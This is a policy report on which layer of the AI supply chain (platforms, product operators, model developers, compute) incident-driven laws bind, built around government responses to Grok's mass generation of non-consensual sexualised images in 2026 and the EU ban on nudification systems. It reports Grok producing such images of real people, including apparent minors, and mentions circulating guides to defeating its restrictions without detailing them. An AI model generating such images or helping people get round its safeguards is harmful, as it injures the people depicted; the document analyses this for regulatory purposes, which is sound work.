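# Which layer of the AI stack incident-driven laws regulate

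## The layers of AI supply and what counts as an incident-driven law

An artificial intelligence product reaches the public through a chain of suppliers, often called the AI stack. Chip makers build the processors, cloud companies rent them out, developers use them to train models, and other firms turn the models into apps and services. Social networks, app stores and telephone carriers then distribute those services or their output. After a public incident, such as when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok posted large numbers of sexualised images of real people on the social network X at the start of 2026, lawmakers have to decide which of these companies to regulate.

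In the United States alone, state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The press tends to call all of these measures "AI legislation", which hides that they put different duties on different companies.

### One image, traced back to the chip

Suppose a teenager uploads a clothed photograph of a classmate to an app. The app returns a fake nude, he posts it to a social network, and another pupil sees it there. That pupil can do little more than report the picture.

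The social network holds the file, the account that posted it and any complaints. It can delete the post and suspend the account. It usually cannot tell whether AI made the picture or whether the girl in it agreed. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that platforms often cannot tell when AI is involved, and that at their volume even a low error rate in screening affects millions of transactions. A complaint from the victim provides much of the missing information, but by then other people have seen the image.

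The company behind the app knows far more, because it receives the original photograph and the instruction and has the result before anyone else does. It can also refuse the request, so it has the best chance of anyone in the chain of stopping this particular picture before it exists. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the safeguards that EU law now requires.

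The app runs on a model whose developer chose the training data and shaped what the model will draw. If the app sends its requests to the developer's own servers, the developer can screen them too. If the app runs its own copy of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), the developer cannot see or screen requests, so it must act before release. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a reasonable case in *Regulating AI Agents* that blocking prohibited content is more reliable at the model than in a patchwork of filters built by every downstream firm. But Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) stress in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that developers of general-purpose models cannot foresee many of the uses people find for them, and that most legal liability depends on foreseeability. Unforeseeability is a weak defence for fake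 nudes, which have been a known use of image generators since at least 2023.

The cloud company charges by usage, so it measures processor hours and energy, and it can cut a customer off at once. Those measurements do not show what is in a picture, and inspecting clients' work more closely could expose their trade secrets. In practice, the cloud company can act against the app only after somebody explains what the app does. The chip maker has even less control over the app. It sold a general-purpose chip, and it can influence who gets such chips but not what anyone draws with them.

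Companies further up the AI supply chain are fewer and more powerful, but they know less about the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein derive from this a rule of thumb that upstream rules suit harms anyone can recognise without context, and downstream rules suit harms that depend on context. Sexual material depicting a child is harmful wherever it appears. Whether a fake nude of an adult is harmful depends on her consent, and a fake video of a politician could be fraud or satire, but a chip maker can't judge either case.

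### Four layers, and companies that sit in several

*Mapping AI Policy* divides the AI supply chain into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms, and end users. Four layers are enough to compare incident-driven laws.

| Layer | Stages on the LawAI map | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution platforms | Enabling platforms | Meta's social networks, Amazon's marketplace |
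| Product operators and deployers | Application deployers | Character.AI, Cursor |
| Model developers | Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Compute providers | Chip makers and cloud providers | Nvidia, TSMC, Amazon Web Services |

The layers used here leave out data suppliers and end users. Data suppliers matter a great deal for privacy and copyright, but the model developer decides what to train on, so their part in a harmful output is counted as the developer's. End users are not suppliers. A teenager who makes a harmful picture may well have committed an offence, but punishing him is an alternative to regulating the stack. The platform layer includes app stores and telephone carriers as well as social media and marketplaces.

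These layers are roles, and one company can hold several. Google rents out computing power through Google Cloud, trains models at Google DeepMind and offers the Gemini chatbot to the public. A law on cloud providers applies to Google Cloud but not to Gemini. Such overlap is common. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reviewed 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built mostly from news reports, and found that the developer and the deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of them.

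Grok shows why a company's role matters more than its name. X restricted the image feature on 14 January, but the standalone Grok app continued to undress people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A duty written only for social networks would have covered X but not the standalone app.

The EU AI Act's terms for these roles don't exactly match everyday usage. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The term covers both the firm that sells an app and the firm that trained the model inside it. A company that does both has separate duties as provider of the system and as provider of the model. A "deployer" is a person or body using an AI system under its own authority,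 such as a hospital or an employer, but not someone using it for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a teenager. "Operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, so it is much broader than "product operator", which in this report means only the company that puts an AI product in front of users.

A company can also change roles without meaning to. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. High-risk systems are those used in a sensitive area such as recruitment, or as a safety part of a regulated product. After the change, the original provider is no longer considered the provider of that system, but it must still hand over technical documentation, disclose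 known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

It is less clear when fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, makes a company a provider. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, find two readings of the Act. Under the first, any fine-tuning makes the company a provider, with duties limited to the change it made. Under the second, which they prefer, the company becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the risk. They contrast this with an unsuccessful Californian bill that set the threshold at $10 million spent on fine-tuning. A spending threshold gives companies certainty, but removing a model's safety training can cost so little that a company doing so would have stayed under it.

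A single rule can bind several layers. The EU's new ban on "nudification" systems covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system that makes such images without consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It applies to companies that sell a tool for this purpose, to deployers, and, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), to companies that sell a general tool without reasonable safety measures.

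### What makes a law incident-driven

"Incident" has no settled meaning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database includes events where AI caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. Another repository, AIAAIC, also requires that the event become public. The EU's narrower category of "serious incident" requires an outcome such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Publicity matters most for tracing the origins of legislation, because legislators cannot respond to a failure nobody heard about. However, Richards and colleagues warn that the press favours surprising and controversial cases, and laws that follow the press will share that bias.

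An incident-driven law, then, is a binding rule whose adoption, content or timing can be traced to a particular publicised failure. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, calls the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents", but a law that merely comes after a scandal need not owe anything to it. Attribution requires at least one of three kinds of evidence:

- lawmakers cite the incident in the text or in debate;
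- they drafted or changed the measure after the incident;
- the measure had stalled, and the incident sped it up.

None of these is conclusive. A sponsor can attach a famous scandal to a bill she wanted anyway. AI failures make the news so often that nearly every new law comes after one, so a later date proves little without an earlier draft to compare. Showing that an incident sped up a bill requires dates for the bill's progress before and after the incident. The claim is plausible if the bill sat in committee for a year and then got a vote within weeks of a scandal, but not if it was already moving.

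The EU ban on nudification apps passes the test because an earlier draft of the law did not include it. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) dates the European Commission's proposal for the package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to 19 November 2025, some weeks before the Grok scandal. Members of the European Parliament then added the ban by amendment, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports the agreement in the context of the global outrage over Grok. The rest of the package, which mainly simplifies other duties under the AI Act and postpones them by up to 16 months, fails the test because the Commission had planned those changes before the scandal. It therefore makes sense to apply the test to single provisions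 rather than whole statutes. Even a clear pass shows only that the incident influenced the law, since Parliament might eventually have banned these apps without it.

The legal status of a measure needs the same care. The EU ban on nudification apps was first a parliamentary amendment, then part of a provisional deal in May 2026, and then part of a regulation in force from 27 July. It began to apply only on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Headlines in May already described the EU as "banning" the apps, although no company was yet under any new obligation.

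Enforcing an existing law is different from enacting a new one. The New York Times (2026) reported that after the Grok images spread, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether the images broke local laws. An investigation can lead to a fine or an order against one company without creating a rule for others. Bills have no legal force until they are enacted, and by Curl and Rozenshtein's figures only about one in eight state AI bills became law in 2025. Courts can also block a law after it is enacted, as federal courts have done with election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds.

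Voluntary accords bind signatories only as far as they choose to honour them, though some carry indirect legal weight. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act.

### Who can be reached, and who could have prevented the harm most cheaply

Reachability means how easily a government can make a party act. It depends on whether the government can identify the party, whether the party is within its jurisdiction, and whether anyone can observe if the party complies. These criteria draw on the conditions for enforcement in *Mapping AI Policy*, which also include a capable regulator and penalties large enough to deter. The definition here leaves out those two because they describe the state more than the company.

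In 9.4% of the cases that Richards and colleagues studied, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and 80% of those cases involved deepfakes. The researchers also found signs that demand for legislation was greatest when neither party was known, even though a law needs somebody to obey it. One example is the Westfield case in New Jersey, where fake nudes of pupils reportedly circulated at a high school in 2023. Police never recovered the images, which made it hard to trace whoever was behind them, while parents, the school and the local council all called for or promised a response. The researchers' sample comes from the news, so it cannot give the true frequency of such cases.

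A state's jurisdiction depends partly on what it can enforce. The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that sell into it, but Hacker and colleagues observe that small states in particular may be unable to reach a foreign developer's staff or assets, whereas they can reach those of a local deployer. Open-weight models make enforcement harder because a model published in one country is available in every other.

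How easily a regulator can observe compliance depends on what the rule demands, even when the rules apply to the same company. An inspector can check whether a chip shipment crossed a border or whether a developer submitted a model for review. It is much harder to establish whether a company's internal safety practice matches its public promises, and doing so usually takes an audit or a whistleblower.

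Whether a law can reach a party does not settle whether that party should bear the duty. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, traditionally holds that liability should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein apply this idea to a user who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medical claims. The company offering the product could have added warnings or guardrails. The platform that spread the answer could have labelled or filtered it, and the user could have checked it with a doctor.

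The user can probably prevent harm from a single wrong answer most easily, by checking it. But a million users would each have to check, while the developer would only have to fix the model once, although a more cautious model might then refuse useful questions from everybody else. Which party can prevent harm most easily depends on which of these burdens are counted, and Curl and Rozenshtein accept that reasonable people will disagree. They suggest starting with developers and deployers for unpredictable system failures, and with the user for deliberate misuse. For material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images, they suggest that it may be right to make the whole production chain jointly liable.

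Judging that a party can address a risk cheaply also assumes that it has the means to act. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that some companies selling directly to customers, perhaps small businesses, lack the power or access to fix every risk in a system they bought from someone else. Such a company could add a warning label but could not retrain the model.

The two ideas can lead a legislature to regulate different parties. The teenager could have avoided the harm without any effort by leaving his classmate's photograph alone, but he is hard to find if he posts under a false name. The social network is easy to find but is the last to learn of the image. A legislature that binds the network has chosen a party it can compel, but it still has to deal with displacement, the movement of the same activity to a service the rule does not cover.

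## How governments answered the Grok image scandal

Government responses to the Grok scandal are unusually comparable because every government faced the same kind of images, from the same companies, in the same few weeks. Their responses had different targets. Indonesia blocked the chatbot, India threatened the social network, Britain introduced an offence for people who make such images, and the EU banned a category of product.

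### What Grok made and what X restricted

Grok is built into X, so a user could reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction, and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) dates the surge in these pictures to late December 2025, soon after the launch of a feature for altering images and video. Most of the people shown were women and girls, and some pictures put them in violent or humiliating scenes. By 3 January, Reuters was reporting a "flood of nearly nude images of real people", according to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026), a list of official reactions up to 16 January.

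The largest estimate of the volume, about 3 million sexualised images, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that extrapolated from a sample of Grok's posts over 11 days. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who followed Grok's posts for a single day in early January, estimated roughly 6,700 sexualised images an hour, a figure that Euronews (2026) repeats without citing a source. At that pace Grok would have needed almost 19 days, rather than 11, to reach 3 million, so either the pace varied a lot or the researchers disagreed about what counts as sexualised.

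Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and links to CCDH. But CCDH estimated the number of sexualised images that appeared to show children, and not all of these would necessarily be illegal. Hendrix and Jahangir record that Australia's online safety regulator reviewed some reported cases for possible child exploitation and by early January had found none that met the legal threshold. Even if only a small share of the 23,000 images met that threshold, that would still be a very large number of crimes.

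X first blamed users, with its Safety account warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January the company announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. From the start, the restriction did not cover the standalone Grok app. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) reports, citing Politico, that the changes also did not apply to users of Grok's built-in assistant.

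In June, journalists at Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of one American politician, on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This is mainly evidence of a failure to remove images, but guides to getting round the January restrictions were also circulating openly, which suggests that people could still make new ones.

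xAI, the company behind Grok, trains the model and runs the chatbot. X distributes the results, and SpaceX now owns xAI. Elon Musk controls all of them. A government could therefore aim at the model, the product or the platform without having to pursue a different owner, which makes the differences between countries more interesting.

### Blocking the chatbot, threatening the platform

On 10 January, Indonesia acted against the product and became the first country to temporarily block the Grok chatbot. It also summoned X executives for talks. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia restricted access a day later. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission said Grok would stay restricted until it had effective safeguards, particularly against content involving women and children.

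Both measures targeted Grok, not X, although most people saw the images on X. A national block usually works through local internet providers, so neither government needed xAI's cooperation. A block is also easy to reverse, and both governments restored access within about a month.

After moving against the chatbot, Malaysian authorities announced legal action on 13 January against X and xAI for failing to act on earlier notices. The commission also said it would investigate X users under a 1998 communications law that makes it an offence to transmit obscene or grossly offensive content. Within about a week, the commission had targeted the product, the platform and the people typing the prompts, all under existing law.

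India directed its response at the platform. According to Hendrix and Jahangir, its Ministry of Electronics and IT sent a notice to X's chief compliance officer on 3 January, alleging that X had failed in its due diligence duties under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the platform rules of 2021. X had 72 hours to report what it had done. It risked losing its safe harbour, the legal protection that keeps a platform from being liable for what its users post, because Indian law makes that protection conditional on due diligence. The loss would apply to X's whole service, not just Grok. By 8 January officials had indicated that they were not fully satisfied with X's answer and would ask for more detail.

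The ministry addressed the platform, but it asked X to prevent the *generation* of obscene images as well as their hosting and sharing. Preventing generation depends on how Grok works, and X could comply only because a sister company runs the chatbot. A notice to a social network that only carried another firm's pictures could not have stopped their generation. Safe harbour probably did not protect Grok's own posts in the first place, since it covers material that other people supply. The rules on synthetic content that India issued later, in 2026, also bind platforms.

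### Investigations under laws already in force

Most other governments first asked whether the companies had broken an existing law. Some of the countries said to have "investigated Grok" had done little by mid-January.

Early on in Brazil, the consumer institute IDEC asked the federal government to suspend Grok, and federal deputy Erika Hilton reported both Grok and X to federal prosecutors and the data protection authority. Australia's eSafety Commissioner was investigating reports received since late 2025, most of them about adults. After lawmakers complained, French prosecutors said they would look into the spread of the images.

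Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, said it was working through the European Commission. The Irish communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, argued that users, not X, were responsible for the images. X's Safety account had taken the same position. The Irish Examiner described O'Donovan's view as a break with his colleagues in government.

American officials put pressure on both xAI and the app stores. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom accused xAI of creating and hosting "a breeding ground for predators", and Attorney General Rob Bonta took up the case. Three senators asked the heads of Apple and Google in a letter to enforce app store terms that appeared to forbid what Grok was doing. The letter was not binding, but it was one of the few attempts to act through the app stores. Senator Ted Cruz said the images violated the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law on intimate images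 that he had sponsored.

The sharpest American action came in November 2026, ten months after the uproar, when the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). According to Harrison Dupré, they allege that the company misled consumers about the safety of its AI products and failed to stop the images spreading on X. They also claim that it deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. SpaceX replied with a long statement stressing the protection of children.

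No court has ruled on these allegations. But if the deception claim succeeds, the company selling the product will be held liable without any special law on deepfakes. According to Clubic, SpaceX's filing for a stock market listing had already put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has finished an investigation of X Corp that he extended to xAI on 15 January. *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports his findings, announced on 11 June, that the images broke the law and that the company's changes did not go far enough. Privacy law suited the case because making the picture is itself a use of someone's personal data, so the commissioner did not have to decide whether X was a publisher or merely a carrier. Under the federal privacy statute, however, he can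 only make recommendations, and a binding order has to come from a court.

The European Commission's main tool against X is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and it later opened a formal investigation. According to Vergnolle, the Commission had still not reached a decision on 3 December.

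Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, the DSA already covered the problem and X failed to comply. Otherwise, a platform can avoid the DSA's risk duties for a risky product by treating it as a separate service.

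### Britain's separate measures for platforms, users and tools

Britain also started with the platform. Ofcom, the media regulator, demanded an explanation from X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to reply and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The Online Safety Act 2023 already required platforms to protect British users from illegal content. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X could also face a ban. The data protection regulator separately questioned X and xAI.

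In October, Ofcom warned X about hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The warning was not a verdict on the Grok images.

The government's second measure targeted individuals. In February 2026 it brought into force an offence of creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one to be created. Parliament had already passed the offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so the Grok scandal affected only when it took effect. That is why Britain had the new offence in force about five weeks into the year, while the EU needed eleven months for its ban.

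The offence applies even if nobody but the maker sees the picture, whereas earlier law concentrated on sharing such images. But the offence puts no duty on xAI or X, and police still have to identify the person behind the account.

The government also planned to ban nudification tools, which would apply to the people who make and supply them. This plan is separate from two measures that did become law, the creation offence and a rule on removing images. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) describes newly enacted British and American rules that require such images to be removed within 48 hours. A removal deadline applies to platforms after an image is published and does not regulate the tool. Its enactment does not show that the ban on tools has taken effect, so the table below lists that ban only as a plan.

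### The EU ban on nudification systems

The EU's ban on AI nudification tools is the clearest case of a new rule about the product. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, called for a ban on nudity apps under the AI Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) connects the call to the backlash against Grok. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that the provision became known as the "Grok amendment". Parliament approved the wider package in June by 423 votes to 57, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June.

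The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the spread of nudification apps in general as the reason for the ban and does not name Grok there. It adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5(1) of the AI Act. They are points (ba) and (bb) in the published text, though commentators have numbered them in various ways.

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the making or altering of the material, so agreeing to be photographed is not enough. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 EU directive. Consent is irrelevant under this point, but there is an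 exception for legitimate work such as police investigations and safety testing.

For both kinds of material the law prohibits three acts: placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service (supplying it for first use) and using it. A new Article 5(1a) then narrows all three. Supplying a system is illegal only in two situations:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose; or
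- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses an image generator with weak safeguards for ordinary work does not break the ban, even if it produces a prohibited picture by accident.

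#### What counts as a reasonable and adequate safeguard

The second situation matters most for a product like Grok, whose makers can say they never intended it as an undressing tool. In January, ordinary users got sexualised pictures by typing a sentence, without altering the software, and the millions of results make it hard to call the outcome unforeseeable. A case against such a product would depend on its safeguards.

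Recital 12, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists possible safeguards at every stage. A provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and outputs, detect abuse and act on complaints, but it does not have to do all of these. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them, short of significant technical modification. The word "sufficiently" leaves much room for interpretation. At Grok's scale, a filter that stops 99% of attempts could still let through thousands of pictures.

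The duty continues after release, when a provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. It could not, for example, ignore a published guide to defeating its filters. Recital 12 sets the highest expectations for companies that keep control of a system through a platform or website, because they can monitor misuse. For open-source releases, corrective steps need only be reasonable given how the provider distributed the system. This is realistic because nobody can recall a downloaded file, but it makes the ban weakest for the tools that are hardest to control.

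#### What the ban leaves out

The ban does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. Yet much of the public anger in January concerned pictures of women in bikinis, and the restriction X announced on 14 January dealt with those pictures. Point (ba) does not stop an EU provider from offering a tool that depicts adults in ordinary bikinis without their consent. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, however, so the ban covers some swimwear pictures.

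The ban also does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, medical uses, or virtual fitting rooms that expose nothing intimate. Under Article 5(1b), changing the background or contrast of an existing intimate picture is not a prohibited manipulation if it doesn't make the picture more explicit. In recital 14, lawmakers rely on these exceptions to defend the ban against free-expression objections. A tool intended to make sexual images of real people can also stay legal if its provider has a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

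#### Who is bound, and who enforces it

The ban applies to providers and deployers. Article 5(1a) refers to use by a deployer, a term that excludes private individuals, so *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) goes too far in saying that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for the prohibited purpose. A teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is a matter for criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place. The British creation offence is aimed at such a person.

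Social networks, app stores and cloud companies have no duty under the ban merely for carrying or hosting someone else's tool. The Commission instead used the DSA to send information requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the day the ban began to apply, according to Stanciuc. It asked how nudification apps reach users through their services and what the companies had done about it.

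The new points concern AI *systems*, so they do not clearly cover a company that publishes only a model for others to build into an app. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, as well as "gateway" sites that place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's name and portrait.

Enforcement is split among regulators, and the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, has exclusive authority over systems whose general-purpose model comes from the same corporate group and over systems integrated into the largest online platforms. Grok should meet both criteria when it runs inside X, and the first when it runs as a separate app. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply.

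For AI systems inside a large platform, recital 32 makes the platform's DSA risk reports the starting point for any assessment. Vergnolle found nothing about Grok in X's reports. The AI Office will probably have to investigate on its own initiative, which it can still do.

National authorities are mostly responsible for small apps built on another company's model, and some are not ready. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Brussels Times reports that Belgium expects to give its telecoms regulator the main role, but that parliament had not yet voted on the necessary law and no date had been set.

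The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower. A nudification app with €2 million in turnover would therefore risk at most €140,000, while a group with €10 billion would risk €700 million. The lower limit may be fair to a small firm with a faulty filter, but it is strange for one whose whole business is the banned product. However, authorities can also order such a product off the market.

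The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, but companies do not yet have final guidance on it. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until they are final, each provider has to judge for itself which safeguards are adequate.

Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. A new ban does not speed up that case, but it does cover tools that the DSA's risk duties miss. Those duties apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, which leaves out a nudification app with a few thousand customers and possibly the standalone Grok app. The ban covers the tool wherever its provider offers it in the EU. Vergnolle's stronger argument is that a regulator that cannot finish a case about child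 abuse images is unlikely to do better with a vaguer standard.

### The responses compared

The table counts time from 1 January 2026, a round date soon after the images began to spread. Cases listed with only an opening date may have closed since.

| Country | Layer bound or targeted | Instrument | New or existing power | Time to legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Platform | Notice to X, with threat to safe harbour | Existing | 2 days | X replied; government asked for more |
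| Indonesia | Product | Temporary block on Grok | Existing | 9 days | Access restored |
| Malaysia | Product; action also announced against X and users | Temporary restriction on Grok | Existing | 10 days | Access restored; legal action announced 13 January |
| UK | Platform | Ofcom investigation | Existing | None from the inquiry itself | Opened 12 January |
| UK | Individual users | Offence of creating intimate images | Passed in 2025, activated after Grok | About 5 weeks | In force |
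| UK | Tool suppliers | Ban on nudification tools | New | None confirmed | Planned |
| EU | Platform | DSA investigation of X | Existing | 7 days for the order to keep documents | Undecided on 3 December |
| EU | Providers and deployers | AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | New | 11 months | Applies since 2 December |
| Canada | Platform and developer | Privacy investigation | Existing | Findings after about 5 months | Concluded: law broken |
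| Ireland | Platform | Referral through the Commission | Existing | None | Depends on the EU case |
| Australia | Platform and product | eSafety investigation | Existing | None from the inquiry itself | Under way in January |
| Brazil | Product and platform | Requests for suspension and prosecution | Existing | None from the requests | Filed in January |
| US (California) | Developer and product | Attorney general's investigation | Existing | None from the inquiry itself | Opened in January |
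| US (Oregon, Virginia) | Product and platform | Lawsuits against SpaceX | Existing | None yet | Filed in November |

Governments that used existing powers could act within days, but they mostly obtained a temporary block or a promise from one company. The EU took eleven months and produced a rule that covers every provider in its market. Britain could bring a new offence into force quickly because Parliament had passed it before the scandal. None of the measures in the table targeted a chip maker or a cloud company.

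These governments responded to the same pictures by regulating different layers, so the harm alone did not determine the layer. Some targeted more than one. The EU pursued X as a platform under one law and banned the tool under another, while Britain investigated the platform, made users criminally liable and planned to ban the tool. Officials in India described the wrong as a platform's lack of diligence, those in Canada as a misuse of personal data, and those in Oregon and Virginia as the deception of consumers. Each description pointed to a party that the government already had some legal means of pursuing.

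## The case for binding platforms, carriers and app stores

Governments responding to the Grok images pursued X more often than any other party. X has close ties to xAI, but the argument for regulating platforms is strongest where the platform has no link to whoever made the tool.

One argument for binding platforms and app stores is that they are few and easier to identify than the makers of harmful apps. A nudification app can have an anonymous owner, a server abroad and customers in many countries. But its pictures tend to reach a victim's classmates through a few large networks, which have offices, lawyers and staff who handle complaints. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reminded major platforms of a new duty in May 2026, it wrote to only 15 companies (FTC, 2026). Outside China, most people get their phone apps from two stores, Apple's and Google's.

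Platforms can also act quickly when they choose to. Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl, was 14 when a classmate turned an innocent Instagram photo of her into fake nudes, which then spread on Snapchat. According to her mother's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Revenge Porn Victims, Experts Share Powerful Testimony During Hearing in Dallas*, Snapchat answered neither a warrant from the sheriff's department nor the mother's own requests. It removed the images after eight and a half months, once a senator's office had reached the company. Snapchat could evidently have removed them earlier, but it had little reason to respond to her mother.

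*Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) gives the economic version of this argument. Many people who misuse platforms are "judgment-proof", meaning they could never pay the damages a court might award, so the threat of a lawsuit does not deter them. The platform has the money and can monitor its service automatically, but it earns money from engagement and loses nothing when the person harmed is not a customer. Liability would give it a reason to spend on prevention. The paper opposes the broad immunity of American platforms, which comes chiefly from Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields them from most liability for what users post. Lawmakers justified that immunity partly by the fear that liability would stifle innovation, but Spier and Van Loo argue that lawmakers never examined the economics properly.

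### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

The standard account of when to hold one party responsible for another's wrongdoing comes from the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant who declines to sign off false accounts is a typical gatekeeper. Kraakman sets four conditions for such liability to work:

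1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoers themselves.
2. The gatekeeper has too little incentive of its own to stop them.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Penalties often fail to deter people who post intimate deepfakes, because many are anonymous and some are schoolchildren with no money. Fines also do little to deter a small developer abroad, who can close one nudification app and open another under a new name. xAI cannot do that, so a government able to sue it has less need to act through Apple's app store.

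The incentives of platforms are harder to judge. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, writes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. That is a poor description of a social network if, as Spier and Van Loo argue, it makes money from whatever holds users' attention. At the Senate hearing, Stefan Turkheimer of the victims' organisation RAINN described a man who put a former partner's intimate photographs on a fake Facebook profile in her name. Turkheimer said Facebook received 400 requests to take them down and refused. App stores have some commercial reason to keep out apps that embarrass them, but they also take a commission on sales. In the Grok case, three senators had to ask them to apply their own rules.

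Reliability is the hardest condition for social networks and app stores to meet. A network can delete every copy of a picture it hosts, but it can't delete the copy on a pupil's phone, which the pupil can send through another service. Auditors have real control because the law requires many companies to have audited accounts, whereas nobody needs a particular social network to share a picture. Apple has more control than a social network because most iPhone owners install apps only from its store, but a nudification service that runs in a web browser doesn't need a store.

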